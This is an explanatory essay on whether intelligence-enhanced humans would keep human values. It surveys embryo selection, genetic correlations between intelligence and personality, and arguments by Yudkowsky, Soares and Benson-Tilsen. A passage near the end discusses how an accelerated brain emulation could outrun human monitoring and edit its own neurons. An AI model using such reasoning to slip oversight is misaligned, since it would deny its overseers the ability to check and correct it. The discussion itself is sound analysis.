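# Would enhanced humans keep human values, and would the good ones keep the bad ones in check?

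## What is the claim that enhanced humans would keep human values?

Human intelligence enhancement, which some advocates call human intelligence amplification, means any method that makes a living person more intelligent, or makes a future person likely to be more intelligent than they would otherwise have been. Much of the public argument about it concerns medical safety, fairness and the history of eugenics, but one group of advocates supports it because they fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far outthinks people in nearly every field. They believe nobody today knows how to align such a system, which means making it try to do what the people affected want or would approve of. They think much more intelligent humans might find out how. It also seems safer to them to create a more intelligent human than a new kind of machine, because a human starts out caring about other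 people.

### The proposal

The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a halt to the race towards superintelligence. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of the book's online supplement, describes how biotechnologists could then raise the intelligence of some researchers, who would spend years or decades on alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the AI companies have to stop first, because even people well past Einstein's level probably could not solve the problem under the time pressure of an arms race.

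Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter humans because they think alignment is solvable in principle, but that a person's belief that they have solved it is not yet good evidence that they have, just as alchemists' confidence was not good evidence that they could make gold. People a step or two beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might catch themselves rationalising, and might stop expecting a clever idea to work when it will not. Yudkowsky and Soares think handing the job to AI would be worse, because a system able to solve the problem would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. They present enhancement as the most promising of several paths that deserve funding, but say it is very uncertain whether it would work.

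Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt online), who spent about a decade on alignment research, much of it at MIRI, adds a second reason in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He argues that if millions of very gifted people were already curing diseases and inventing things, there would be less motive to gamble on AI for the same benefits. He has since become quite pessimistic about alignment. In the discussion under his post *New cause area* (2026), he says he is unsure whether enhanced people would help more by solving alignment or by finding another way to make the world safe.

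Either way, the plan needs enhanced people who want to help. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs do not: "the smartest humans have the same basic prosocial motivations as the rest of us". They say enhanced people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. They limit this claim to modest enhancement, where people don't have to keep their minds intact while growing them millions of times larger. They also accept that a weaker "human alignment problem" would remain, consisting of bad incentives and possible power grabs.

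*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and claims that a biological superintelligence would avoid the alignment problem entirely. The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks people reach this conclusion only by assuming it. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), he describes enhanced humans as in effect a successor species. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to his essay, quotes his complaint that advocates credit humans and their "transhuman creations" with some ineffable access to human values that AIs supposedly lack.

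### One person, or a whole population

The word "pre-aligned" combines two separate questions. The first is whether a kind person who becomes far more intelligent stays kind. The second is about a population in which some people are willing to do grave harm for gain, ideology or pleasure. If many of its members become far more intelligent, does the mix of motives stay roughly the same, and can the decent majority still restrain the rest?

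*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* makes separate arguments for individuals and for the population. It starts from the premises that people who grow up in today's societies have pretty good values and that humanity, taken as one entity, does too. In both cases, it infers that a somewhat modified version would stay close to the original.

The two questions can have different answers, though. If enhancement changes nobody's motives, a sadist remains a sadist but plans better. Whether that ends in disaster depends on how much better everyone else has become at stopping him. If enhancement instead shifts motives slightly in random directions, some kind people turn cold. The population may still cope, because most of its members care about others and the ones who have changed share no common goal.

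Even a complete answer about individual motives would leave much open, because ordinary safety depends on more than each person's kindness. As Benson-Tilsen puts it, "strong moral majorities regulate moral deviators". He sees two dangers when only a few people have a powerful technology. A deviant minority might capture it and escape society's control, which is a failure of restraint. Or the minority that already has it might start to deviate, which is a failure in the motives of the enhanced people themselves.

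### What "keeping values" can mean

People also mean different things by keeping one's values. The simplest meaning is continuity, where the person wants the same things after enhancement as before. A looser standard is endorsement, which allows motives to change as long as the earlier self would have approved, as most people would approve of becoming more patient. A change the earlier self would not have approved of is called value drift. Often, though, people are asking whether the enhanced person is good for everyone else.

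A con man who becomes brilliant and goes on cheating has kept his values in the sense of continuity. His earlier self would presumably be delighted, but everyone else is worse off. A nationalist who comes to care about foreigners as much as compatriots has lost continuity, and his younger self might be appalled, but most of the world is better off. A harder case is a kind person who becomes much better at reasoning and concludes that some terrible act now would help far more people later. The motive is arguably the same. The earlier self would probably have recoiled, though perhaps only because they couldn't follow the argument.

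These meanings can diverge widely. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* imagines enhanced humans who form their own state, build a giant dome around it, make the land outside unlivable and kill everyone else. The note calls this very bad, but also "still … a human future", and treats that as pretty important. Someone who wants enhancement in order to protect the people now alive would probably disagree. For that purpose, enhanced humans must be good for others, and continuity is useful mainly as evidence that they will be, if they were good for others before enhancement.

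Continuity and endorsement are also hard to apply to embryos, because both require an earlier self and an embryo has no motives to keep. For a child whose parents chose its genome, the question becomes whether the child grows up to care about people roughly as other children do, and any approval has to come from the parents or from society at large.

### How much enhancement

In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen uses "strong enhancement" to mean a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius or a genius into a world-class one. His definition of intelligence includes judgement and creativity as well as mathematical skill, but excludes kindness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Enhancement in this sense would greatly increase the abilities he includes, and the hope is that kindness would stay about the same.

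The usual unit for such gains is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely a trait varies. IQ scales set the average at 100 and one SD at 15 points. About one person in 44 reaches an IQ of 130, which is 2 SDs above average, and about one in 30,000 reaches 160, or 4 SDs. At 6 SDs, or 190, it is one in a billion, or perhaps eight people alive today. At 7 SDs, or 205, it is roughly one in a trillion, so probably nobody alive. These high scores indicate rarity on a bell curve more than any measured ability, because too few people reach them to calibrate a test.

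In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen sets the goal at many people 7 SDs above the mean, and no higher, because he sees risks in making unnecessary changes to the process that creates humans. Millidge is considering IQs in the 300s, more than 13 SDs above the mean. Some of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore about the size of the enhancement. A person could accept that motives survive a gain of 30 IQ points but doubt that they survive a gain of 200.

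### The methods, and what exists in 2026

Embryo selection is the only method on the market for raising a future person's expected intelligence. A clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, and a company calculates a polygenic score for each, which sums the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. The parents then choose among the embryos. Live Science (2026) names four companies that offer this: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, Genomic Prediction and Orchid originally refused to select on traits such as height or IQ, and Nucleus broke with this. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported in May that Orchid still calculated only health risks, while Herasight also predicted height and longevity. The same month, Small (2026) reported in *Parents Are Paying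 $50,000 to Pick Their Babies’ Eye Color and IQ* that screening for high IQ was among the services on offer.

By a rough calculation, choosing among a few embryos yields only a small gain in IQ. Benson-Tilsen reported in 2024 that genetic scores explained about 12% of the variation in IQ. Siblings have about half the genetic variance of strangers, so predicted IQ would vary among one couple's embryos with a standard deviation of about √0.06, or 0.24 SD. The best of ten embryos would on average be about 1.5 times that far above the mean, a gain of about 0.38 SD, or just under six IQ points. The actual gain is probably smaller, since such scores predict worse within families than across a population.

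Stronger forms of germline engineering would go much further. Scientists would edit many variants in a stem cell, or run repeated rounds of selection in the laboratory, and then make a child from the result. Benson-Tilsen uses the same kind of score to estimate the gain. A score that explains 12% of the variance correlates with IQ at √0.12, or slightly more than one third, so a genome 10 SDs up on the score should give an expected gain of about 3.3 SDs, or 50 points. This assumes that the effects keep adding up far outside the range of living people. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter who runs a gene-editing company extends the same logic to a predicted IQ of about 1,700, but concedes that it is unclear whether anyone could create such a person in a meaningful sense.

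The main obstacle is that nobody has a reliable way to turn an edited cell into a sperm, an egg or an embryo that will develop normally. In a comment under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen guesses that roughly $200 million to $1 billion might plausibly solve the technical side in five or ten years. The children would then have to grow up. In *Isn’t AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, he writes that this family of techniques, which he calls reprogenetics, is nonetheless probably the best way to strong enhancement. One reason is that geneticists can compare large numbers of living people who differ in their genes and abilities, while no such data exist for a new brain drug.

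Methods for adults are all further off. Benson-Tilsen reviewed them in 2024, and in March 2026 he wrote under *New cause area* that he had found no big updates since then that made them look more feasible.

- Gene editing in adults would carry helpful variants into brain cells. Delivery is difficult, the editing tools damage DNA, and many of the relevant genes have finished their work by adulthood. He puts an optimistic ceiling at 2 or 3 SDs.
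- Brain implants would link distant brain areas, or two people's brains, through electrodes. Implants in 2024 provided fewer than 10,000 connections, against the million or more that he thinks a major effect on one person's problem-solving would need, and electrodes killed more neurons than they recorded.
- Added neural tissue would mean growing 100 million or more neurons in a dish and transplanting them. Surgeons have tried smaller transplants to treat brain damage, but nobody knows how to grow high-quality neurons for the purpose.
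- Whole-brain emulation, or uploading, would run a simulation of a particular person's brain on a computer. Scientists understand little about the slower processes in neurons that thinking depends on, and Benson-Tilsen rates the danger of distorted values higher here than with any other method.

### A selected team or general access

What the claim has to establish depends on who is enhanced. Yudkowsky and Soares picture a selected "crack team", which may not be small, since their plan relies on a large number of enhanced researchers. They expect the problems of trust to be manageable if the members start out visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises only slowly, and they work in an institution with good incentives. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, the book site's call for collaborators, adds that people seem to have a chance of telling candidates who are actually kind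 from those who are somewhat sociopathic. This is more cautious than the claim about prosocial motives in the smartest humans, because it allows that some candidates would be dangerous and relies on people to identify them.

Benson-Tilsen instead assumes general access, where nearly everyone who wants enhancement can get it. He thinks restricting it to morally good people would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught, particularly for a technology that parents already use to lower their children's risk of disease. He also considers general access the stricter test, because a defender can't assume that only good people get the extra brainpower.

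If 1% of people are psychopaths, a randomly chosen team of twenty has an 18% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰), and a team of two hundred has an 87% chance. Careful selection could greatly reduce those odds, and the small-team plan then depends on how well the selectors judge character and whether the members' motives last. If a million people are enhanced instead, the same 1% means ten thousand psychopaths, and safety depends on whether the other 990,000 can hold them in check. One commenter on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* is comfortable with a 1% share for this reason, though he finds 10% a bit high.

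Selecting a team for its altruism is also hard to combine with the method closest to working, which is engineering an embryo's genome. An embryo has no track record of altruism, and the child receives the whole enhancement at conception, so nobody can increase it gradually and watch for changes. Unless one of the adult methods works, the organisers would have to wait for a generation of enhanced children to grow up and then choose the kindest. Those they turned down would be just as intelligent and would live in the same society as everyone else.

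## Why would a much smarter person still care about others?

A commenter once put a simple challenge to Benson-Tilsen. The hard part of aligning an AI, the commenter wrote, is raising its intelligence while keeping its preferences the same, and this is still a problem when the mind belongs to a human. Benson-Tilsen agreed that values are at stake whenever someone changes a mind, and more so here than usual. But he thinks that someone who modifies a human has major advantages over someone who builds a mind from scratch. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on some of the same advantages. Put together, the case for expecting kindness to last has five premises:

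1. Concern for others comes from things that enhancement leaves in place, such as the brain's basic architecture, its emotions, the body and childhood.
2. The enhancement is small enough that these things go on working as they do in people now.
3. One enhanced person still has limited power, both over the world and over their own mind.
4. Intelligence rises gradually, and other people can see the results and correct mistakes.
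5. The person cared about others to begin with.

### Any goal with any intelligence

The orthogonality thesis, a well-known idea in AI safety, holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal. If so, a genius could want almost anything, including things that are terrible for everyone else. This may seem to refute the idea that a much smarter person would still care about others.

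But the thesis is about which minds are possible, and an enhanced human would be made by changing part of an existing human brain. Even if any level of intelligence can be combined with any values, making a kind person smarter might leave their kindness intact. That depends on how separate intelligence and kindness are in the brain, which the thesis can't tell us. It does mean we can't assume that enhanced people would be kind simply because they were intelligent. Yudkowsky accepts the thesis and still thinks that a decently raised human who became smarter might well become nicer, because of what was in that person at the start.

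### Do the sources of kindness stay in place?

The first advantage Benson-Tilsen gives is that enhancement starts with a human. He lists some things that determine human values: a childhood, the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain that help select actions), a stomach, a body with human sensations, and built-in empathy. Most methods of enhancement would adjust this system without replacing it.

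*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, a post about AI designed to learn as a brain does, proposes that a person comes to find some things good and others bad through a lifetime of updates, which trace back to reward signals from around the hypothalamus and brainstem. On this account, an enhanced child whose reward signals were unchanged would still find a friend's company pleasant and a friend's distress unpleasant. The child would use their greater intelligence to pursue aims learned from ordinary human feelings.

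The same post also shows how this could fail. If an intervention made the idea of the moon feel good enough compared with justice, friendship and eating, the person's plans and even philosophy would eventually involve the moon. So the argument holds only if enhancement leaves the reward signals roughly unchanged and the lifetime of experience stays roughly normal.

Benson-Tilsen himself gives reasons to doubt that childhood would stay normal. In the first part of his series on enhancement and existential risk, he suspects that some very bright children are already traumatised by bullying, stifling schools and a lack of peers. Some notice that the adults around them only pretend to follow their own rules. These children lose faith in society and look for ways to upend the world alone. He calls parts of this speculative, and says that for all he knows the problem could affect 4% or 40%. He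 expects the problem to ease once many such children can spend time together.

The first enhanced children would not have that benefit. In a country with a million births a year, only about 33 children of any given age reach an IQ of 160, and they are scattered across the country. A child at 205 would probably have no equal anywhere. Benson-Tilsen, in a list of possible arguments against enhancement, many of which he does not hold, adds that society's ways of instilling ethics and giving support were not made for such people. If enhancement is controversial, others may persecute them, and they may become selfish or nihilistic in response.

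The word "empathy" is also ambiguous. Benson-Tilsen counts empathy as part of intelligence but leaves kindness out, which makes sense if empathy means working out what someone else feels. Good nurses and good con men both have that ability, and enhancement could greatly improve it without making anyone care more. The kind of empathy that matters to the argument makes another person's pain unpleasant to watch, and nothing in the definition of enhancement guarantees that this kind would improve too.

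### How small is the change?

Yudkowsky and Soares see an enormous gulf between people and AI in thinking and motives, and a similar gap in how well people can understand an AI's mind. They don't expect modest enhancement to create either gap. But whether a step or two beyond Einstein counts as modest depends on who is enhanced. It might be a small gain for someone already at Einstein's level, but a very able researcher with an IQ of 145 would have to gain 45 points just to reach 190, which is strong enhancement.

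The best evidence for this premise is that very intelligent people already exist and mostly seem to have ordinary human motives. An average person who gained 30 IQ points would be at a level that more than 180 million living people have reached, so there is a long record of how people at that level behave. There is no such record for someone who went from 175 to 205.

Benson-Tilsen defends his target of 7 SDs by arguing that people at 6 SDs exist, so it would be surprising if going a little further were impossible. He would expect a gain of 15 SDs to go badly, though he says he is wildly guessing. His reasoning seems sensible for engineered embryos, which would carry unusual numbers of variants that ordinary people already have. It is weaker for implants or transplanted neurons. An adult who reaches an IQ of 150 that way is no smarter than some naturally gifted people but got there by a different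 route, so the good behaviour of naturally gifted people tells us less about how the enhanced adult would behave.

A gain in ability can be dangerous if judgement doesn't keep up, even when motives stay the same. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength. The child would do little harm if they also gained an adult's self-control, but without it the result would be disastrous, even though the child is as affectionate as before. Enhancers would aim at IQ because it is easy to measure, and wisdom might not rise with it.

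### What limits one enhanced person?

Benson-Tilsen's second advantage is that a human body limits what one mind can do. The skull limits the size of the brain, and a person has only one pair of hands, one voice, and attention for perhaps one and a half things at a time, so they can't do very much without other people. Another commenter pointed out that the skull isn't literally the barrier, since an infant's skull can stretch. The tighter limits are the size of the head at birth and the genes that control how often early brain cells divide. Benson-Tilsen replied that he meant skull size to stand for several such limits, and the correction doesn't change the practical point.

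People also have limited power to reprogram themselves. Someone can adopt a new rule of thumb, such as always checking borderline cases, and may be able to influence how they form concepts. But they can't redesign how their neurons behave by thinking about it, and drugs change that behaviour only very crudely. So a person who decides that compassion is a weakness can't simply get rid of it.

I think the limit on self-reprogramming is the more relevant of the two, because it affects whether motives last. The limit on bodily power only reduces the damage if they don't, and not always by much. Dictators have ordinary human bodies and do most of their harm through other people. Someone much better at persuasion might find it easier to recruit helpers, so needing them is a weaker safeguard than it first appears. The limit on self-reprogramming may not be permanent either. It depends on the state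 of neuroscience, and enhanced neuroscientists might be very good at building tools to change brains.

### Can people go slowly and watch what happens?

Benson-Tilsen argues that nobody knows which setting would make an AI a genuinely creative thinker without also starting runaway growth. In humans, he expects more artificial connections, transplanted neurons or favourable genetic variants to have a fairly continuous effect. The fourth advantage he gives for enhancing humans is that people can observe the results. With genetic enhancement, researchers could see which variants tend to produce sociopaths and select against those, though not too strongly. He finds this distasteful and says it would need extreme care.

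Both advantages are strongest for adult methods, where one person could receive a small enhancement, live with it for a while and stop if their friends became worried. With embryos, a gradual increase has to happen from one generation to the next. A commenter under *HIA and X-risk part 2* expects that at least one lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood before a second received larger changes, and guesses, without having studied it closely, that useful enhancement is about fifty years away. If each step added 15 points and observers waited until the children were twenty, a gain of 45 points would take three steps and sixty years, which would tempt someone in a hurry to skip a step.

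Watching enhanced people also reveals large changes more easily than small ones. If 1% of people are psychopaths, as assumed earlier, and enhancement doubles that share, observers should expect two cases among the first hundred enhanced adults instead of one. But a group of a hundred would contain two or more about a quarter of the time even if enhancement had changed nothing. Observers would need roughly 800 enhanced adults for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance threshold. A rise to 20% would be obvious in the first hundred.

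These figures assume that observers can recognise a psychopath. Benson-Tilsen worries that ordinary society may be worse at detecting when enhanced people are lying or mistaken. If so, the results would become harder to interpret as the stakes rose.

### Could people watch and steer their own motives?

The safeguards described so far are outside the person's control. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a LessWrong post about connecting a brain to an artificial network through an implant, argues that people could also guard their own values. AI developers are trying to steer a training process that searches through far more possibilities than they can picture, and they can't understand much of what it produces. A person, by contrast, has some access to their own mind and can act on what they find there.

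According to the post, people would notice their feelings in finer detail and better understand where those feelings came from as they became more intelligent. Someone might notice that they care less about outsiders than about their own group, recognise this as an evolved bias and work against it. Hardly anyone does this now with a good understanding of neuroscience or evolutionary psychology, so the post treats today's people as poor evidence of what is possible.

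The post also acknowledges that ordinary people are bad at keeping their values stable, for example when they are newly powerful. A person with depression may know exactly what has changed and badly want to enjoy life again, yet have no idea how. The post also describes an epilepsy patient with an electrode in her brain, who found that pressing a button stimulated an erotic circuit and pressed it so much that she neglected her obligations. Changes this disabling are less worrying for everyone else, because the person becomes less capable. It would be worse if someone lost concern for outsiders but otherwise functioned well. The post offers no tools for handling changes that are hard to predict, and no good design for an implant that would greatly improve thinking while keeping introspection intact.

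More fundamentally, seeing a motive clearly doesn't tell anyone whether to keep it. Introspection helps people protect whatever they already want to protect. It would help someone who wants to stay kind, but an ambitious person who introspects well might find guilt inconvenient and learn to quiet it. The enhancement would also change the faculty people use to check their motives. The post offers no measurements showing which effect is larger.

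It also uses "value stability" in an unusual sense, to mean roughly a person's tendency to take some decisive action that secures a long period of reflection for humanity while changing culture as little as possible. A person could have that tendency and still be unkind to their neighbours.

### Promises and general kindness

A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* thinks the post left out a central quality, a record of keeping promises, especially promises the person kept to their own disadvantage and without expecting a later reward. The commenter guesses that if a mind ever grows enormously and still treats people well, it will quite possibly be because it kept a commitment.

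General kindness doesn't specify whom to be kind to, unlike a promise to help the people now alive. A kind person who became vastly more intelligent might conclude that they should do as much good as possible for all possible beings. The commenter thinks this can easily turn into some form of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. The commenter also thinks nearly every version of utilitarianism would approve of using the matter in existing people's bodies for something better.

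The post's author replied that this was a good point but doubted the conclusion. Someone devoted purely to pleasure might kill people to reuse their atoms, but someone devoted to kindness probably wouldn't, because killing people isn't kind. The author also admitted having no principled way to select people who would keep such a commitment.

I find the commenter's point partly persuasive. A promise still applies when a clever argument suggests that breaking it would do more good, which is when a very intelligent person's kindness might go wrong. But a clever person is also good at finding loopholes, and can decide that circumstances have changed. The commenter compares the problem to staying committed to a partner through years of personal growth, but says that partners grow together, while the enhanced person would have to keep caring about people who could no longer be their intellectual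 companions. An embryo also can't make a promise before it is enhanced.

### Would thinking harder make motives kinder?

People have conflicting desires, such as to be generous and to be rich, or to be honest and to be liked. A more intelligent person might settle more of these conflicts and end up with values that fit together better. A LessWrong commenter I couldn't identify expects this in both enhanced humans and superintelligent AI. But people often settle an inner conflict by subordinating one desire to another, so most of the original desires may lose out.

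The commenter still expects humans to be safer, because they would resolve the conflicts in a way that people today would endorse on reflection. The values they settled on would be more likely to include care for weaker creatures and for those whose wishes are muddled. An artificial mind would start with different drives and reflect on them differently, so it would probably settle on different values.

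This is plausible for someone whose compassion is strong at the start. Someone else might end up putting ambition first and using compassion to serve it. That person would also have become more coherent, and might be quite satisfied with the result. It is also unclear whether even kind people would still agree with one another after thinking for a very long time.

### Cruel people have human brains too

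I think the main objection to the whole case is that every torturer has had a human brain, human emotions, a body and a childhood. Their skulls also limit the size of their brains, and they can't rewrite their neurons. If someone enhanced a torturer slowly and under observation, the first four premises could all be true, and the result would still be a more intelligent torturer.

An enhanced person who resembles humans in general is much less likely to want something utterly alien, and other people are more likely to be able to understand them. But humans include both people who give a kidney to a stranger and people who enjoy causing pain, so the resemblance is weak evidence about whether the enhanced person will care about others.

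For an adult, the argument therefore depends mostly on the fifth premise. Our main reason to trust an enhanced researcher is that this particular researcher was decent before, and the other premises are reasons to think that the earlier record is still a guide. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* proposes looking for candidates with long careers spent helping others and interviewing their friends and relatives, but accepts that this still means trusting someone to be good. The record also shows only how a candidate behaved under ordinary temptations.

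An embryo has no such record. The best forecast is that the child will turn out within the usual human range, perhaps close to its family. That may be acceptable for one child among millions, if the rest of society can cope with the occasional bad result, but it would be a poor basis for giving that child great power.

### Why emulations are a special case

Whole-brain emulation fits the five premises worst of any method. A faithful emulation of a kind adult would still have that adult's memories and character, so the childhood and the record of decent behaviour would carry over. But it would lack a body unless the programmers simulated one, and without hunger, hormones or a face, it might gradually come to feel differently about people who have them.

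The limits on one person's power would largely disappear for an emulation. It has no skull to limit the size of its brain, and someone could give it more memory, run it faster or make thousands of copies. It could also edit its own simulated neurons, while a biological person can't edit neurons by introspection. Benson-Tilsen makes an exception for emulation on these points, and thinks some ways of linking several people's brains might also loosen the limit on individual power.

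The commenter who stressed promises suggests changing a mind in small parts and keeping an earlier version that can inspect the new one and undo the change. This is far easier with software than with a brain, though it works much better if the new version is honest with the old one. However, an emulation could run too fast for people to monitor. At 10,000 times human speed, it would live through about 27 years between one daily check and the next. The operators could run it more slowly, but nothing in the technology would force them to.

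## Could changing the brain change the motives?

Every method of enhancing intelligence changes genes, cells or wiring that also help to produce ambition, fear and affection, so it could change a person's motives too. The case for expecting kindness to last assumes that these feelings and drives would stay roughly as they were. How much they would shift depends on the method, and for most methods the evidence is indirect.

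### Genes that affect several traits

Germline engineering has the best evidence, again because living people carry the variants. The main worry is pleiotropy, where one genetic variant affects several traits. *Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025) describes research that linked 579 variants to poor self-control and related behaviour. About 93% of them were in parts of the genome that earlier studies had linked to some other trait. One had turned up in a study of how the heart recovers after exercise.

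Geneticists summarise the overlap between two traits as a genetic correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. At zero, the variants that raise one trait have no overall tendency to raise or lower the other. De la Fuente, Londoño-Correa and Tucker-Drob (2025), in *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors*, estimated these correlations for general intelligence, using the genetic component that seven cognitive tests share:

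| Trait | Genetic correlation with general intelligence |
|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | −0.39 |
| ADHD | −0.28 (−0.14 after allowing two tests their own links to ADHD) |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.25 |
| Loneliness | −0.15 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.12 |
| Openness to experience | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Autism | 0.08 (not significant) |

Choosing variants for intelligence should have mostly good side effects, such as making schizophrenia and bipolar disorder rarer. The exception is that it might slightly lower conscientiousness, which covers organisation, productivity and responsibility. A slightly less conscientious genius might be less reliable about keeping promises, which matters if promises are part of what keeps a powerful person decent.

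Two other correlations are harder to interpret. *Genome-wide association study of positive and negative affect reveals shared genetic architecture* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.19 between cognitive ability and negative feelings. The standard questionnaire for such feelings covers hostility, but also guilt and shame, so a lower score could mean a gentler person or a less scrupulous one. *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci* (2025) finds that genetic variants linked to higher cognitive ability are also linked to more willingness to wait for a larger reward, but patience can serve harmful aims as well as good ones.

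The trait closest to kindness that geneticists have studied on a large scale is agreeableness, which covers compassion, respectfulness and trust. *Associations Between Polygenic Scores for Cognitive and Non-cognitive Factors of Educational Attainment* summarises work by Demange and colleagues, who split the genetics of education into a cognitive part and a non-cognitive part, which covers everything else that keeps people in school. The non-cognitive part correlated positively with agreeableness, while the cognitive part's correlation was either negative or close to zero.

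The side effects depend partly on which score a clinic uses. Selecting on a score for years of education would raise intelligence less efficiently than selecting on a score for intelligence, but might make children slightly more agreeable. It could also raise psychiatric risk, since *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (2021) gives a correlation of 0.26 between the non-cognitive part of the education score and schizophrenia. This part is not entirely non-cognitive, because it still correlates at 0.31 with other measures of intelligence.

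A clinic could change the direction of a side effect just by training its genetic score on a different intelligence test. *Crystallized and fluid cognitive abilities have different genetic associations with neuropsychiatric disorders* (2025) separates fluid ability, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, which is closer to accumulated knowledge. Variants linked to higher fluid ability tend to go with a lower risk of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, while those specific to crystallised ability go with a slightly higher risk (genetic associations of 0.11 to 0.15).

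Two traits may be genetically correlated because the same variants affect both, or because one trait causes the other. For example, intelligence might protect people from loneliness by helping them find work and friends. If so, an adult made more intelligent by an implant might also become less lonely. If the variants instead affect sociability directly, only the genetic methods would have this side effect. The published correlations combine both kinds of effect, and they can also reflect who volunteers for studies and who marries whom.

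### How much could a small correlation matter?

A correlation of −0.12 sounds negligible, and for embryo selection it is. For strong enhancement it may not be. If clinicians choose variants only for their effect on IQ, the expected change in another trait is roughly

change in trait = genetic correlation × gain in IQ × √(heritability of trait ÷ heritability of IQ)

with both changes in SDs. Heritability here means the share of the variation between people that comes from genetic differences. Benson-Tilsen puts it at more than 70% for IQ, and twin studies put most personality traits between 30% and 60%. With 70% and 40%, a gain of 50 IQ points would lower conscientiousness by about 0.3 SD, which moves an average person to the 38th percentile. A gain of 7 SDs would move them to the 26th.

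The effect is larger at the extremes. Suppose that concern for others follows a bell curve, that the lowest 1% are dangerous, and that the genetic correlation between concern and intelligence is −0.1. About 1.9% of enhanced people would fall below the old cutoff after a gain of 50 IQ points, and about 3.6% after a gain of 7 SDs. If the correlation were +0.1 instead, those shares would be about 0.5% and 0.2%.

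Current data are barely precise enough to distinguish these cases. De la Fuente and colleagues' estimate for conscientiousness has a standard error of 0.04, so the true figure could easily be 0.08 higher or lower. If a study estimated the correlation for agreeableness at zero with the same precision, the true correlation could still be −0.08, enough to lower the trait by 0.2 SD over a gain of 50 points.

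Agreeableness is also unusually hard to study. In *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study*, Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues (2025) searched for genetic variants linked to five broad personality traits, with more than 600,000 people for each trait. They found 703 independent variants for neuroticism, for which they had data on over a million people, and only 39 for agreeableness. Common variants explained 4.8% of the differences in agreeableness, the least of the five traits. Nature later published a version of the work, and Nature Asia (2026) gives a range of 7.4% to 10.6% across the five traits.

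Part of the difficulty is that agreeableness may not be quite the same thing everywhere. The genetic results for it have an average correlation of 0.72 between groups of people, compared with 0.90 for the other four traits. *Personality Genomics* gives a hypothetical example in which Americans find sarcasm more disagreeable than the British do. A variant that made people sarcastic would then look like a variant for disagreeableness only in the United States. A clinic checking whether using its intelligence score harmed kindness would run into the same problem.

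### Outside the range of living people

These sums also assume that effects keep adding up linearly, but Benson-Tilsen gives reasons why they might not in *Downside risks of genomic selection* (2022). A person who can lift a heavy weight can't lift four times as much by burning four times the calories. Bodies work well within the range they evolved for, and some of their systems fail just outside it.

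Benson-Tilsen's main example is Robert Wadlow, who grew to almost nine feet, had circulation problems and died at 22. Wadlow was about 15 SDs above the average male height, and Benson-Tilsen would expect IQ enhancement to go badly at the same distance from average. A hormonal disorder caused Wadlow's growth, so he isn't a direct test of combining ordinary genetic variants. But if height itself caused some of his illness, the example is still relevant, because a thousand height variants together could overwhelm the heart and blood vessels even if any fifty of them would do no harm in a body a few centimetres taller than usual.

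For intelligence, most of the possible failures he lists are physical, such as poor blood flow, a difficult birth or an overcrowded brain. One is closer to motivation. Human brains may be tuned near a threshold that lets groups of neurons explore different options without falling into unresolvable conflict, and a brain pushed past that threshold might be unstable. He also mentions that an enhanced child might have more extreme and less regulated emotions. He presents all this as a deliberately broad list in which some items are unlikely, and he doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

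The score can also become a poor guide to judgement at extreme values. It measures whatever goes with high test results among ordinary people, and an extreme score might come from variants that help with tests without improving judgement. Links between traits can change outside the usual range too. Variants that raise the risk of most of the psychiatric disorders Schwaba and colleagues examined also tend to raise openness, yet people's measured openness is mostly unrelated to whether they have these disorders. One explanation in *Personality Genomics* is that the link holds among healthy people and disappears among the severely ill.

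Benson-Tilsen stops at about 7 SDs because of risks like these. That is a sensible compromise for physical health, but the few people at 6 SDs are weaker evidence about motives than about health, because nobody has measured how kind they are.

### Does a more intelligent brain have a hidden cost?

Advocates of enhancement often discuss a principle called Algernon's law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon* whose surgically raised intelligence doesn't last. If evolution could easily have made some change to the human brain and didn't, the change probably brings no net benefit to reproduction. So if intelligence helps people have surviving children, any easy way of increasing it should also have a drawback.

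The downside could be a change in motives, but it could equally be a need for more food, which hardly matters where food is plentiful. Benson-Tilsen lists several ways around the law, and they have different implications for what the enhanced person would want.

The safest change is to remove harmful mutations. Everyone carries many slightly damaging variants, because natural selection is too weak to remove them all as new ones arise. Clinicians could select against them much more strongly. A brain with fewer of these errors would be closer to what natural selection already favours, so there is little reason to expect the person to be colder.

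Engineers can also use things that evolution never had, such as metal wires, cooling devices and unlimited electricity. If a change depends on these, its absence in nature doesn't show that it has a drawback, but nature also provides no evidence that it wouldn't harm people's motives.

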